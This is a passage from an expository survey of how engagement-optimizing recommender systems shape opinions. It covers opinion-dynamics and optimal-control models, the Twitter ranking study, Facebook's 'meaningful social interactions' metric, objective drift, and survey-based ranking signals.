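Raising δ enough to halve D therefore cuts the gain to a quarter. The relation between gain and distortion does not depend on δ, so more randomness moves the platform along a fixed curve and cannot increase the gain at a given level of distortion.

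The user in this model absorbs every headline the feed shows her, whether or not she clicks on it. A feed that chose between the two positions by coin toss would favor neither, so any bias in her long-run opinion must come from how the headlines are selected. Rossi and colleagues regard the assumption that she absorbs every headline as cautious. If only the articles she opened affected her, she would mostly absorb those she already agreed with, and the bias would be stronger.

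According to Mariano and Frasca's *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang and colleagues, 2019) shows that positions can drift to extremes when a recommender does not keep exploring. In the model of Rossi and colleagues, the weight a also limits drift, because it keeps pulling the user toward her initial opinion. The 0.5 rule has no such pull, so without random items it moves users all the way to 0 or 1.

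### Users who cut back or leave

A user who absorbs every headline cannot protect herself by refusing to click. Suppose instead that only what she watches affects her, and that she notices the feed changing her mind. She can then watch less. As an illustration, return to the first model and let k(t) be the share of each item that she watches:

x(t+1) = x(t) + α·k(t)·(r(t) − x(t)).

Her opinion starts at 0.52 with α = 0.1, and she sees only items at 1. If she watches 20 percent less of each item than of the one before, her opinion settles at about 0.71. But she then watches the equivalent of only five full items in total, so she has in effect given up the feed. If she cuts back more slowly, watching half of the second item, a third of the third and so on, her opinion still approaches 1, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit and so does the total pull on her opinion.

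A user who stays attached to her first opinion doesn't have to go so far. With the weights from the table, a starting opinion of 0.3 and a feed that shows only +1 articles, she settles at 0.65 if she takes in everything. If she takes in half, and her current opinion keeps the unused weight, she settles at about 0.53. Halving her consumption reduces the shift by only a third, because only her original opinion counteracts the articles she still takes in.

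Other users react by leaving, which can change the opinions found on a platform without changing anybody's mind. In an example that De Pasquale and colleagues take from earlier work, 495 of 1,000 users belong to one group and 505 to another. In each round, a member of the smaller group has a 40 percent chance of getting a recommendation, and a member of the larger group has a 50 percent chance. Users who get no recommendation leave, and newcomers join the groups in proportion to their current size. On average, the smaller group falls from 49.5 percent of users to about 26 percent in ten rounds. Someone comparing the average opinion before and after might think the feed had persuaded people.

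### One feed for a whole network

People also influence each other. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that diverse recommendations may have little effect on someone who talks mainly to like-minded friends. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) therefore models the recommender as part of a social network. It uses the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which each person repeatedly averages the opinions around them but keeps some weight on their own initial opinion. The recommender is an extra member of the network that does not average in anyone else's opinion. At each step it takes one position u between 0 and 1 and shows it to all the users connected to it.

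Users engage more when u is close to their opinions, so the recommender chooses u to keep the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − u)² small. Sprenger and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. The model-free controller sets u to the current average of all opinions. The predictive controller uses an exact model of how the network behaves to plan the next 50 values of u. It applies the first, observes the new opinions and plans again.

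In 1,000 simulations of networks with 20 users, the predictive controller always did better, but usually by very little. In the most sparsely connected networks, the average user's opinion ended up 0.5 percent away from where it would have been without recommendations. The largest individual shift exceeded 90 percent under either controller. This percentage is relative to the opinion without a recommender, so a move from 0.02 to nearly 0.04 would count as a shift of more than 90 percent.

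The difference between the controllers was much larger in a network of six people, one of whom was a radical with a fixed opinion of 0. The others started between 0.59 and 0.83 and ignored him. The recommender that planned ahead had a 57 percent lower engagement cost than the model-free controller and caused a 24.9 percent greater average opinion shift. Since it could not move the radical, it moved the other five towards him so that one item would suit all six.

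In a simplified version, five identical moderates settle at 0.14 + 0.8u, where u is the position the feed shows. They settle at 0.7 if the feed reflects their own opinion, and the feed can move them anywhere from 0.14 to 0.94. Showing the average of all six opinions, including the radical's, leads to u = 0.35 and moderates at 0.42. The best constant position is about u = 0.12, which puts the moderates at 0.23. The moderates then disagree with the feed more than they did under averaging, but the radical disagrees with it much less, so the total squared disagreement falls from 0.147 to 0.082.

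This effect depends on everyone receiving the same item, and a personalized feed could show different content to the radical user. Sprenger and colleagues argue that platforms group users into pools that share recommendations. Their result is more relevant to such pools than to a feed that scores each post separately for each viewer. They also prove that opinions settle within their initial range under both controllers. In this model, the feed can pull moderates towards an existing extreme, but it cannot make anyone more extreme than the most extreme person already present.

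Both controllers need to know every user's opinion, which platforms do not observe. *Network-Aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran et al., 2026) presents a recommender without this requirement. It relies on click data, balances engagement against polarization, and has guarantees of stability and optimality for Friedkin-Johnsen networks, according to *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026).

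Researchers can use clicks in place of measured opinions only if they know how the two are related. Under the click rule of Rossi and colleagues, someone who clicks on 60 of 100 supportive headlines has an estimated opinion of 0.2. A different rule would give a different estimate from the same 60 clicks.

### Recommendations as an optimal control problem

Optimal control means choosing the sequence of actions that minimizes an objective summed over time. In *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) apply it to users who hold opinions on several related topics and receive personal recommendations on each. They ask which objectives produce a sensible feed.

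Let xᵢₖ be user i's opinion on topic k, uᵢₖ the stance of the recommendation she receives, and x′ᵢₖ the rate at which her opinion changes. Then

x′ᵢₖ = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(xⱼₖ − xᵢₖ) + sᵢ(x°ᵢₖ − xᵢₖ) + (uᵢₖ − xᵢₖ) + (Σₗ dₖₗxᵢₗ − xᵢₖ).

The four terms pull her towards the opinions of her contacts, her inner belief x°, the recommendation, and her views on related topics. The numbers g, s and d set how strongly her contacts, inner belief and related topics affect her. A recommendation equal to her present opinion has no effect. Mariano and Frasca restrict the links between topics so that opinions settle at an equilibrium x_eq when the feed exerts no pull. If opinions diverge instead, the feed must be the cause.

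The platform minimizes a cost that adds up over an unlimited time. The cost has six terms, shown here for one user and one topic, except for the term that compares neighbors:

| Term | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −w_E·x·u | Rewards recommendations that share the sign of the opinion |
| Polarization | w_P·x² | Penalizes opinions far from zero |
| Deviation | w_D·(x − x_eq)² | Penalizes opinions far from where they would settle without the feed's pull |
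| Effort | w_U·u² | Penalizes strong recommendations |
| Neighbors | w_F·Σ gᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)² | Penalizes different recommendations for connected users |
| Mismatch | w_M·(u − x)² | Penalizes recommendations far from the present opinion |

The weights express value judgments. The polarization term, for instance, penalizes every strong opinion, even one that the whole network shares, so it measures how extreme people are rather than how divided. The mismatch term appears in the July paper but not in the March one.

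The main result is a limit on the engagement weight. Leave aside the neighbor term and the effect of x_eq, and collect the remaining terms into

q·x² − 2s·x·u + r·u²,

with q = w_P + w_D + w_M, s = w_E/2 + w_M and r = w_U + w_M. Completing the square turns this into

r·(u − (s/r)·x)² + (q − s²/r)·x².

The platform can always make the first part zero by choosing u = (s/r)·x. If q is larger than s²/r, the second part is still positive whenever the opinion is nonzero, and the best policy brings opinions to rest. If q is smaller, the same choice of u yields a reward that grows with the square of the opinion. For a whole network, Mariano and Frasca give a sufficient condition of the same form, which compares the smallest penalties in the network with the largest engagement weight.

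In the September paper, Mariano and Frasca design controllers that stay on the safe side of this limit. This splits the problem into two easier ones, finding the best resting point for all opinions and finding the feedback that steers the network there. The best feedback may make each user's recommendations depend on the opinions of everyone in the network, so they also develop versions that use less information.

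The paper's example has 20 users in four communities, with opinions on three topics. It uses an engagement weight of 0.6 and penalties of 0.4 for polarization, 1 for deviation, 1.5 for effort and 0.8 for mismatch. With these penalties, the engagement weight could rise to about 2.9 before the condition failed.

### When engagement gets too much weight

A smaller problem, invented here as an illustration, shows what happens on both sides of the limit. Let one user's opinion follow

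x′ = −x + u,

and let the platform pay a running cost of

x² + u² − 2e·x·u,

where e is the weight on engagement. The platform can hold the opinion where it is by showing u = x. At e = 0.5 this costs x², so a strong opinion is expensive to maintain. At e = 1.5 it costs −x², which is a reward. Holding an opinion at 0.8 then earns sixteen times as much as holding it at 0.2, so more extreme opinions always pay.

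Below e = 1 the best policy has a simple formula. Write the total future cost as P·x² and require that no other choice of u lowers it. This leads to

u = (1 − √(2 − 2e))·x,

and the opinion then fades at the rate √(2 − 2e).

| e | Best recommendation | Time for the opinion to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.41x | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.55x | 1.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.86x | 4.90 |

The platform shows mildly opposing content when it puts no weight on engagement, neutral content at e = 0.5, and almost exactly what the user already thinks as e approaches 1. The opinion still fades in every row, but more slowly as e rises, so the platform would see correction weaken gradually before any runaway.

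Above e = 1 there is no best policy, because the total reward has no upper limit. At e = 1.5, for example, showing items one and a half times as strong as the opinion gives a reward of 1.25x², more than holding the opinion steady does. The opinion also grows, so later rewards are larger still. Adding a mismatch penalty of any weight would not change this, because the penalty is zero when u = x.

Mariano and Frasca find less obvious failures. In one of their examples, the opinion on one topic follows x′ = −3x + u, with a running cost of 3x² − 4xu + u². If the platform shows u = 2.9x, the opinion fades slowly and the total cost is −0.95 times the square of the starting opinion. With u = 2.99x it is −0.995 times that square, so a slower fade always lowers the cost. But u = 3x stops the fading, and the total cost jumps to zero. The lower bound is −1 times that square, but no policy reaches it.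 The March paper's example of this failure does not work as described, because showing u = 3x in that example makes the opinion grow and earns a growing reward, so the cost falls without limit.

Even when an optimal policy exists, it can be harmful. If the cost is (u − 3x)² and the opinion follows x′ = −2x + u, showing u = 3x keeps the cost at zero while the opinion grows exponentially. This is a one-topic version of Mariano and Frasca's example with two linked topics. In another of their examples, opinions under an optimal policy settle on one topic and grow without bound on the other.

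Inner beliefs also make control harder because they push opinions constantly in one direction. In an example with ten users, the controller can correct for this push, but the average opinion on one topic still grows at a rate of 0.5 while differences between users shrink at a rate of 1.5. A measure of disagreement would therefore improve even as the users' opinions move away together. For other weights, no constant correction can offset the push, and the standard formula gives no controller.

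The equations put no limit on x or u, so these runaway opinions should not be taken as forecasts. A real platform cannot show a post three times as partisan as its most partisan user. If the illustration limited recommendations to between −1 and 1, an opinion that started in that range would stay there, and with e = 1.5 the reward would be highest when the opinion was held at one of the two ends. Mariano and Frasca list unconstrained recommendations among the limitations of their work. They also assume that the platform knows every opinion and every link in the network.

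The result is most relevant to systems that optimize over long periods. A feed that scores only the next reaction does not solve this long-run optimization problem, though it may still move opinions, as the recommender of Rossi and colleagues does. Under the condition, a designer who optimizes for the long run must increase the penalty for polarization as the weight on engagement grows, because a penalty that is too small is not enough.

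### Anger, persuasion and missing measurements

Most of these models treat engagement as a sign of agreement. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with content that offends or enrages them. X's published weights give a reply ten times the value of a like, and a reply can be an insult. If users clicked on what they oppose, a feed that seeks clicks would show them opposing items. If their opinions also moved towards what they saw, the feed would pull them back to the middle.

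That conclusion depends on a further assumption, because people may also react against what they read. Mariano and Frasca cite an article from 2018 by Bail and colleagues with the title *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. In the one-user model, a user who moves away from items changes by −α(r − x) instead of α(r − x). The two uncertainties together give four cases:

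| | Opinion moves towards the item | Opinion moves away from the item |
|---|---|---|
| Users click on what they agree with | Extremes | Middle |
| Users click on what they oppose | Middle | Extremes |

The recommender maximizes clicks in all four cells, so knowing its objective does not tell an observer which way it moves people. Real users probably do not all belong in one cell, and the same person might like a friend's post in the morning and argue with a stranger in the evening. A platform that inferred opinions from clicks would also mistake an angry reader for a supporter, and would then steer using an estimate with the wrong sign. The case for showing random or diverse items applies to the first column, since in the second they might push people further from the views they encounter.

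The update rules are also simple in that each item has the same pull on a given user, regardless of how many similar items she has seen or whether it comes from a friend or a stranger. Rossi and colleagues defend averaging with experiments in which people's opinions were closer together after a discussion than before it, both face to face and online. Those experiments support a pull between people who exchange views, but they are weaker evidence about a person who scrolls past a headline alone.

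Even if the models are right about the direction of the effect, they don't determine its size. In the one-user rule with α = 0.1, it takes ten items to move someone from 0.52 to 0.83. With α = 0.001 it takes about 1,050, and with α = 0.00001 more than 100,000, by which time the person's job and friends, and the dispute itself, may have changed. In the model of Rossi and colleagues, the effect depends on the weight of headlines relative to that of the original opinion. If the two are equal, a feed with δ = 0.05 shifts the long-run opinion by 0.45. If the original opinion weighs 99 times as much as the headlines, the shift is 0.009, too small for most surveys to detect.

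Rossi and colleagues tried 116 combinations of weights. For users who start at zero, the average click rate ranged from 50 percent, where headlines had no influence, to about 90 percent, where the original opinion had no influence. The model can therefore represent both a feed that changes almost nothing and one that largely determines what people think. None of these simulations takes its weights from real users. Sprenger and colleagues drew their networks at random. Mariano and Frasca chose numbers that produce each kind of failure, but note that a platform would have to estimate the social links and the strength of inner beliefs from data.

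Click logs alone are not enough to estimate the missing weights. If a user clicks more and more on one side's articles, her opinion may have moved, or the recommender may have become better at finding articles she would always have clicked on. To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare the opinions of similar people who were given different feeds, using a measure that does not depend on clicks, such as a survey. Field experiments try to make this comparison.

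## Engagement as feedback and the drift of the objective

Researchers running a field experiment can ask people what they think, but a platform that fills millions of feeds relies mostly on recorded reactions, which leave much of what users think and feel unknown.

### What a reaction leaves open

In control theory, a system is observable if someone who knows its inputs and outputs can work out its state. Watch time alone does not make users observable, because two people can watch the same twenty clips for the same length of time when one is enjoying them and the other cannot sleep.

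Suppose that two things keep a user watching, enjoyment a and habit b, and that her watch time in minutes is

y = a + b.

Suppose a viewer's watch time is a + b, where a is the minutes due to enjoyment and b is the minutes due to habit. An evening of 30 minutes fits a = 30 and b = 0, but also a = 10 and b = 20. Recording more evenings like it only gives a more precise estimate of the sum. A second signal that combined a and b differently would separate them. If the viewer also rated the evening, and the rating followed z = a − b, a rating of 30 would indicate pure enjoyment and −10 would indicate the second case. Habit can affect the rating without making it useless, as long as it affects the rating differently from watch time.

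The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) places signals on a spectrum from impulsive to deliberative, according to the user's state of mind. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that signals on X do differ in what they reveal. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users, collected their feeds with a browser extension, and had a language model label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring. They then compared the order of importance of these values with the order users reported, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders).

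Users' reposts matched their stated values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans. The correlations were lower for likes (0.25 and 0.22) and close to zero for replies (−0.07 and 0.06). The accounts people followed posted content in line with their values (0.30), but the values that X's ranking promoted from among those posts correlated slightly negatively with the users' own (−0.15).

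Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that X, which weights replies heavily, then shows them more such posts. They have not tested this loop causally. The data on users' own reactions are also limited, with 961 reactions from 149 people.

On YouTube Kids, the company's app for young children, some of the feedback was missing. In 2017 the writer James Bridle published an investigation of disturbing videos on the app, some of them violent or sexual. YouTube had relied on viewers to flag such videos. But as Liu and Dean point out, a small child may not realize that a video is disturbing or may be unable to react. Watch time therefore does not necessarily fall, and nobody flags the video until an adult sees it. YouTube later switched to creators it had approved in advance. This restricts what the recommender can show, so the missing signal does less damage,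 but it does not make the children's state more observable.

### Longer sessions that are worth less

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) study a platform that aims to make its users happy but can only measure how long they stay. They compare the user to a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A kind host refills the bowl, though the guest may have hoped someone would take it away.

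Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive. Each item appeals to it with probability p, and when one does, the user moves on to the next item without thinking. System 2 looks ahead. After each item it still wants another with probability q, and while it does, an item is worth v̄ to it on average. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could have been doing. Once system 2 no longer wants another item, she can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1.

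A session therefore has a phase that she wants, with an average length of 1/(1 − q) items, and a phase that she does not want, with an average length of p/(1 − p). The expected session length T and net value S are

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the second expression is negative, system 2 keeps her off the platform, and both quantities are zero. Take q = 0.9, v̄ = 1.5 and W = 1, and let the platform choose items that are harder and harder to stop consuming:

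| p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | None, she stays away | 0 |

The user's sessions grow by half while their value to her falls to zero, and then she quits abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and prove that, on this path, session length peaks exactly where net value reaches zero.

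The platform could also have reached 14 items per session with better content. If p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.93, the average session is again 14 items, but its net value is 7 instead of 1. The spread of session lengths would differ between the two cases, but a platform could tell them apart by it only if it knew that its users followed exactly this model.

An appeal to system 1 is not always bad for the user either, since items that are hard to stop consuming may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v̄ = 1.5 + 0.4p. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, the net value grows from 5 to 6 and sessions grow from 10 to 11 items. Beyond that point, sessions keep growing while the net value falls, reaching zero at about 18.6 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to net value only up to p = 0.5, and session lengths do not show where that point is.

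A platform can learn something from quitting that it can't learn from session length, because in this model system 2 decides whether to quit. With the numbers in the table, a user visits only if W · E[T] is at most 15. At p = 0, users visit if their alternatives are worth up to 1.5 per item, but at p = 0.8 the limit drops to 1.07, so the people with the best alternatives leave first. A platform that tracked its number of users would therefore notice some of the damage, but only after those people had left.

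The model treats system 2's preferences as the user's real preferences, which is a value judgment. It also assumes that past use does not change an item's value, so it describes overconsumption rather than addiction in the full sense. Its main point holds even without a profit motive, since a charity's browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed would make the same mistake if it learned from the same behavior.

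### Twitter's ranking and its users' own ratings

Testing whether a real feed diverges from what its users want requires both kinds of signal for the same posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected both on Twitter in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm selected for each of 806 American users, hiding the page while it did so. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported how the tweet made them feel about their own side and the other side.

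Using the chronological tweets as the baseline removes much of the effect of whom people choose to follow. The effects below are in standard deviations, so 0.47 is a shift of about half the typical spread between users.

| Outcome | Algorithm compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
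| Hostility toward the reader's or author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm's choices to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that a platform tests its ranking by whether people come back. Readers reported being happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

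Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform when the timeline is ranked, so by that measure they clearly prefer it. When asked, though, users say they like the ranked timeline only slightly better overall, and they like its political tweets less. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues predicts this gap between use and stated preference, although the experiment cannot show that impulsiveness causes it. The gap may also arise because people give survey answers that sound more high-minded than their real wishes.

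The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty collected. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's timeline. But nearly all the reduction came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from their feelings after reading the algorithm's timeline. A feed that gave people what they ask for might be calmer but more one-sided.

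That result comes from a very small pool, half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen, whereas a platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. They rated every tweet, while a person scrolling skips most of them. The study measured immediate reactions at one point in time, so it provides little evidence about lasting attitudes.

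### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

Milli and colleagues took their snapshot of Twitter long after its users and authors had adapted to its ranking. The documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show such an adaptation from the start at Facebook, now Meta.

In late 2017, people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before, according to Metz's 2021 CNN report, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Facebook responded with a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which it announced on 11 January 2018 as a way to favor posts from friends, family and groups. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, told CNN that the company had been slightly overvaluing time spent and undervaluing meaningful interactions.

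Staff had just over a month to set the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, and learned that respondents cared more about who had reacted than how. Staff also gave some posts extra likes or comments and used the results to predict how many further posts people would write. The weights therefore reflected both what people found meaningful and what kept them posting.

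Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, an RSVP to an event 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. It could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two users were, for example 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Merril and Oremus (2021) found in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that emoji reactions had already counted five times as much as likes since 2017.

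This example uses two posts with invented reaction counts. In the calm post, a woman announces that the village library is reopening, and in the angry one, a man accuses the council of betraying the village.

| Interaction | Points each | Calm post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 120 (120 points) | 20 (20 points) |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 (50 points) | 40 (200 points) |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 2 (10 points) | 12 (60 points) |
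| Significant comments | 30 | 4 (120 points) | 20 (600 points) |
| Total | | 300 | 880 |

The angry post has fewer interactions than the calm one, 92 against 136, but almost three times the score. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or word pieces, a rule that includes "You people have completely lost it" but excludes "Congratulations!" The closeness multiplier can reverse the result. If the people quarreling are all strangers, the angry post drops to 264 points, below a calm post that only friends have discussed. If they are members of the same group, the angry post keeps its 440 points.

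MSI worked by the measures Facebook watched most. According to an internal note from November 2019, MSI raised interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent in the feed during 2018, although it reduced the number of daily Android users in India.

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to a senior Facebook official that the new ranking rewarded divisiveness, and his staff felt pressure to make bad content, according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative after the change. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning.

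Facebook staff reached similar conclusions from their own data. In November 2018 one employee found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and then found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and domains. The employee warned in a memo that the financial incentives Facebook created did not appear to match its mission. A year later, according to a press account carried by the Brazilian outlet Canal Meio, an internal study found that angry, "haha" and "wow" reactions seemed more frequent on misinformation and low-quality political news than on other political and health content.

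None of this evidence shows how much of the change MSI caused. Parties have reasons to blame Facebook for their own tone, and elections and scandals also make people angry. About fourteen months after the launch, the tracking company NewsWhip found that divisive topics such as abortion and guns had risen and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Nieman Lab, reporting these findings, added that such content might have risen even without a boost from the algorithm. Still, publishers, parties and Facebook staff have different interests, and they all described a change in the same direction.

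Facebook changed the formula repeatedly. By September 2018 it was using a mix of MSI and more video in 11 countries. It later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it announced that it would give the reaction zero weight and exclude deleted and single-character comments. If all 40 emoji reactions to the council post were angry, a zero weight would lower its score from 880 to 680, still more than twice the calm post's score, because the comments supply most of the points. The blog note *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds* reports that setting the weight to zero had no effect on engagement, so the earlier weight seems to have harmed users without a matching gain to the company.

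A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change" because the company had already ranked posts by likes, comments and shares. She said that MSI was based on considerable internal and external research, that Facebook had run three tests on a subset of users, and that it kept refining the formula. The company also attributed partisan divisions to history, according to the Fox Business headline *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*.

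### How the objective drifts

Liu and Dean think it plausible that long comments became strongly linked to hostility only after Facebook launched the metric. If so, the weights were reasonable when staff chose them and became wrong because Facebook used them. This is objective drift, a growing gap between what a ranking objective was meant to achieve and what optimizing it produces as people and the platform adapt.

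A small invented model shows how the gap opens. Let A be the value of the discussion under a post, let B be the number of comments that come from mere provocation, and let the platform count comments,

M = A + B.

At first, posts average A = 6 and B = 1, so they get 7 comments on average. A and B vary independently between posts, with bell-shaped distributions and standard deviations of 3 for A and 1 for B.

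1. The signal tracks the aim. Each comment above the average predicts Var(A)/(Var(A) + Var(B)) = 9/10 of a unit of extra value.
2. Ranking rewards the signal. If the feed picks posts with 12 comments, five above the average, their expected value is 6 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5. At this point the metric does what its designers wanted.
3. People produce more of the signal. Suppose the effort that yields one unit of value could instead provoke two comments. Authors who want to reach readers move some effort across, until the averages are A = 4 and B = 5.
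4. The link to the aim weakens. Some authors provoke a great deal and others hardly at all, so the standard deviation of B grows to 4. If A still varies as before, an extra comment now predicts only 9/25 = 0.36 of a unit of value. If the most provocative authors also offer the least substance, it predicts even less.
5. The metric still rises. The average post gets 9 comments instead of 7, although its value has fallen from 6 to 4. Posts five above the average get 14 comments, but their expected value is only 5.8.

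A model that predicts comments could remain perfectly accurate throughout, since it never has to predict A.

The outcome depends on whether provoking a comment in step 3 takes less effort than earning one with a better post. If provocation took more effort, authors who chased comments would write better posts, and the metric would rise along with progress toward the aim. The accounts from Poland and Spain suggest that provocation took less effort for political parties.

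Facebook's three tests before launch could hardly have revealed this. A test on a subset of users covers the first two steps, because it shows how readers respond when existing posts are reordered. But a party writes the same post for all its followers and has little reason to change its tone while only a few of them have the new ranking.

Friend connections, like comments, can lose their meaning as a signal. In a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", which Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, a Facebook employee argued that a boring friend takes up a user's attention every day in a chronological feed, whereas a good ranking model hides that friend's posts. Accepting a friend request then has almost no downside, and friendship shifts from "I care about you" to a vague chance of future interest. As the list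 of friends grows, each entry becomes weaker evidence of whom the user is close to. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

### Who chooses the next metric

The people who could correct a drifting metric are themselves part of a feedback loop. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement for more daily users. But retention does not help a ranking model choose between two posts for a particular viewer. The 2025 review *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes this gap between a platform's high-level goal and the decisions a recommender has to make. Teams fill the gap with measurable signals such as comments, and they launch changes that do well in experiments.

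Facebook's evidence for ranking itself came from such experiments. The May 2018 presentation called this evidence "extensive, and nearly universal", since usage drops immediately wherever Facebook turns ranking off. This is strong evidence that ranking increases usage, but the same presentation argued that ranking made the overall experience worse, and usage figures cannot show whether it did.

The later history of MSI follows the same logic. Facebook had introduced the metric to favor friends over public content and to stop overvaluing time. In early 2019, Metz reports, its ranking team concluded that optimizing MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" and that ranking public content was a better strategy. The team was judging a metric meant to capture meaningful interaction by whether it increased visits. A company that keeps only the metrics that increase visits will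 tend to end up optimizing for visits, whether or not those metrics track anything else. For a similar reason, Tran's analysis of TikTok treats the developers' reliance on engagement metrics as the root of the app's other hazards.

Public criticism also influenced Facebook's ranking weights. A July 2020 document on the angry reaction records that staff consulted the communications department on whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". Outside pressure led to a correction here, but to the one number outsiders could easily understand, not to the larger weight for comments. According to Newser's summary, Mark Zuckerberg worried that remedies might make people engage less with Facebook.

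### Asking users directly

Asking users directly is the obvious way to make their state more observable, and platforms have done this to some extent for years. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues cite, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies predict users' answers to surveys about single posts and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve retention. The Knight-Georgetown Institute nonetheless calls the use of surveys as ranking signals "far from pervasive". Both may be true, since a company can collect survey answers and give them very little weight.

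Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) is the most detailed recent account of survey-based ranking. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of its short videos to answer "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers showed that only 48.3 percent of the videos that the old rules for guessing interest classed as true interests really were. A model trained on the answers raised this share to 63.2 percent and found 66.1 percent of the true interests, compared with 45.4 percent under the old rules.

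Facebook now modestly boosts videos with a high predicted rating and demotes those with a low one. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure.

These changes improve what the platform can measure, but the survey reaches few people, so the model has to estimate everyone else's answers from the main model's engagement predictions and from data on the user and the video. It can learn that people in general give low ratings to a kind of video they watch to the end, but it cannot distinguish a contented viewer from a regretful one if their records are the same.

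*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar result from a seven-day test on a short-video platform. Reported satisfaction rose and dissatisfaction fell, while watch time and time in the app increased. The paper interprets the longer watch time as a sign of sustained value to users, but seven days are too few to show that. The survey answers are better evidence than watch time, because longer sessions can accompany either a gain or a loss in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues.

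Other systems let users state their wishes without waiting for a survey. Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reported on a "Not Interested" button for Reels. *CLEAR* (2026) describes an Instagram system that lets users declare or suppress interests. Suppressed interests still reappeared, but they did so 11.8 percent less often on the same day and 24 percent less often at 28 days when Instagram also demoted similar videos instead of only filtering out direct matches. Part of the evaluation still relies on engagement, because it counts declared interests for which the user watched a matching video for at least three seconds.

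*Shape Your Feed* (2026) goes further and lets people use ordinary language to tell the feed what they want. In a test over several months with adults in the United States and Canada, users gave less negative feedback than a control group that had only fixed options such as "spam". Their consumption of content matching their interests rose by 0.16 percent. So small a gain could mean that few people used the feature or that it changed little for those who did.

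None of these signals addresses the one-sidedness that Milli and colleagues found in their stated-preference timeline, but bridging-based ranking attempts to. The small nonprofit platform Sparkable, for instance, gives visibility to posts rated highly by users who have previously disagreed on other topics. A post that pleases only one camp cannot do well under this rule, however much that camp wants to see it.

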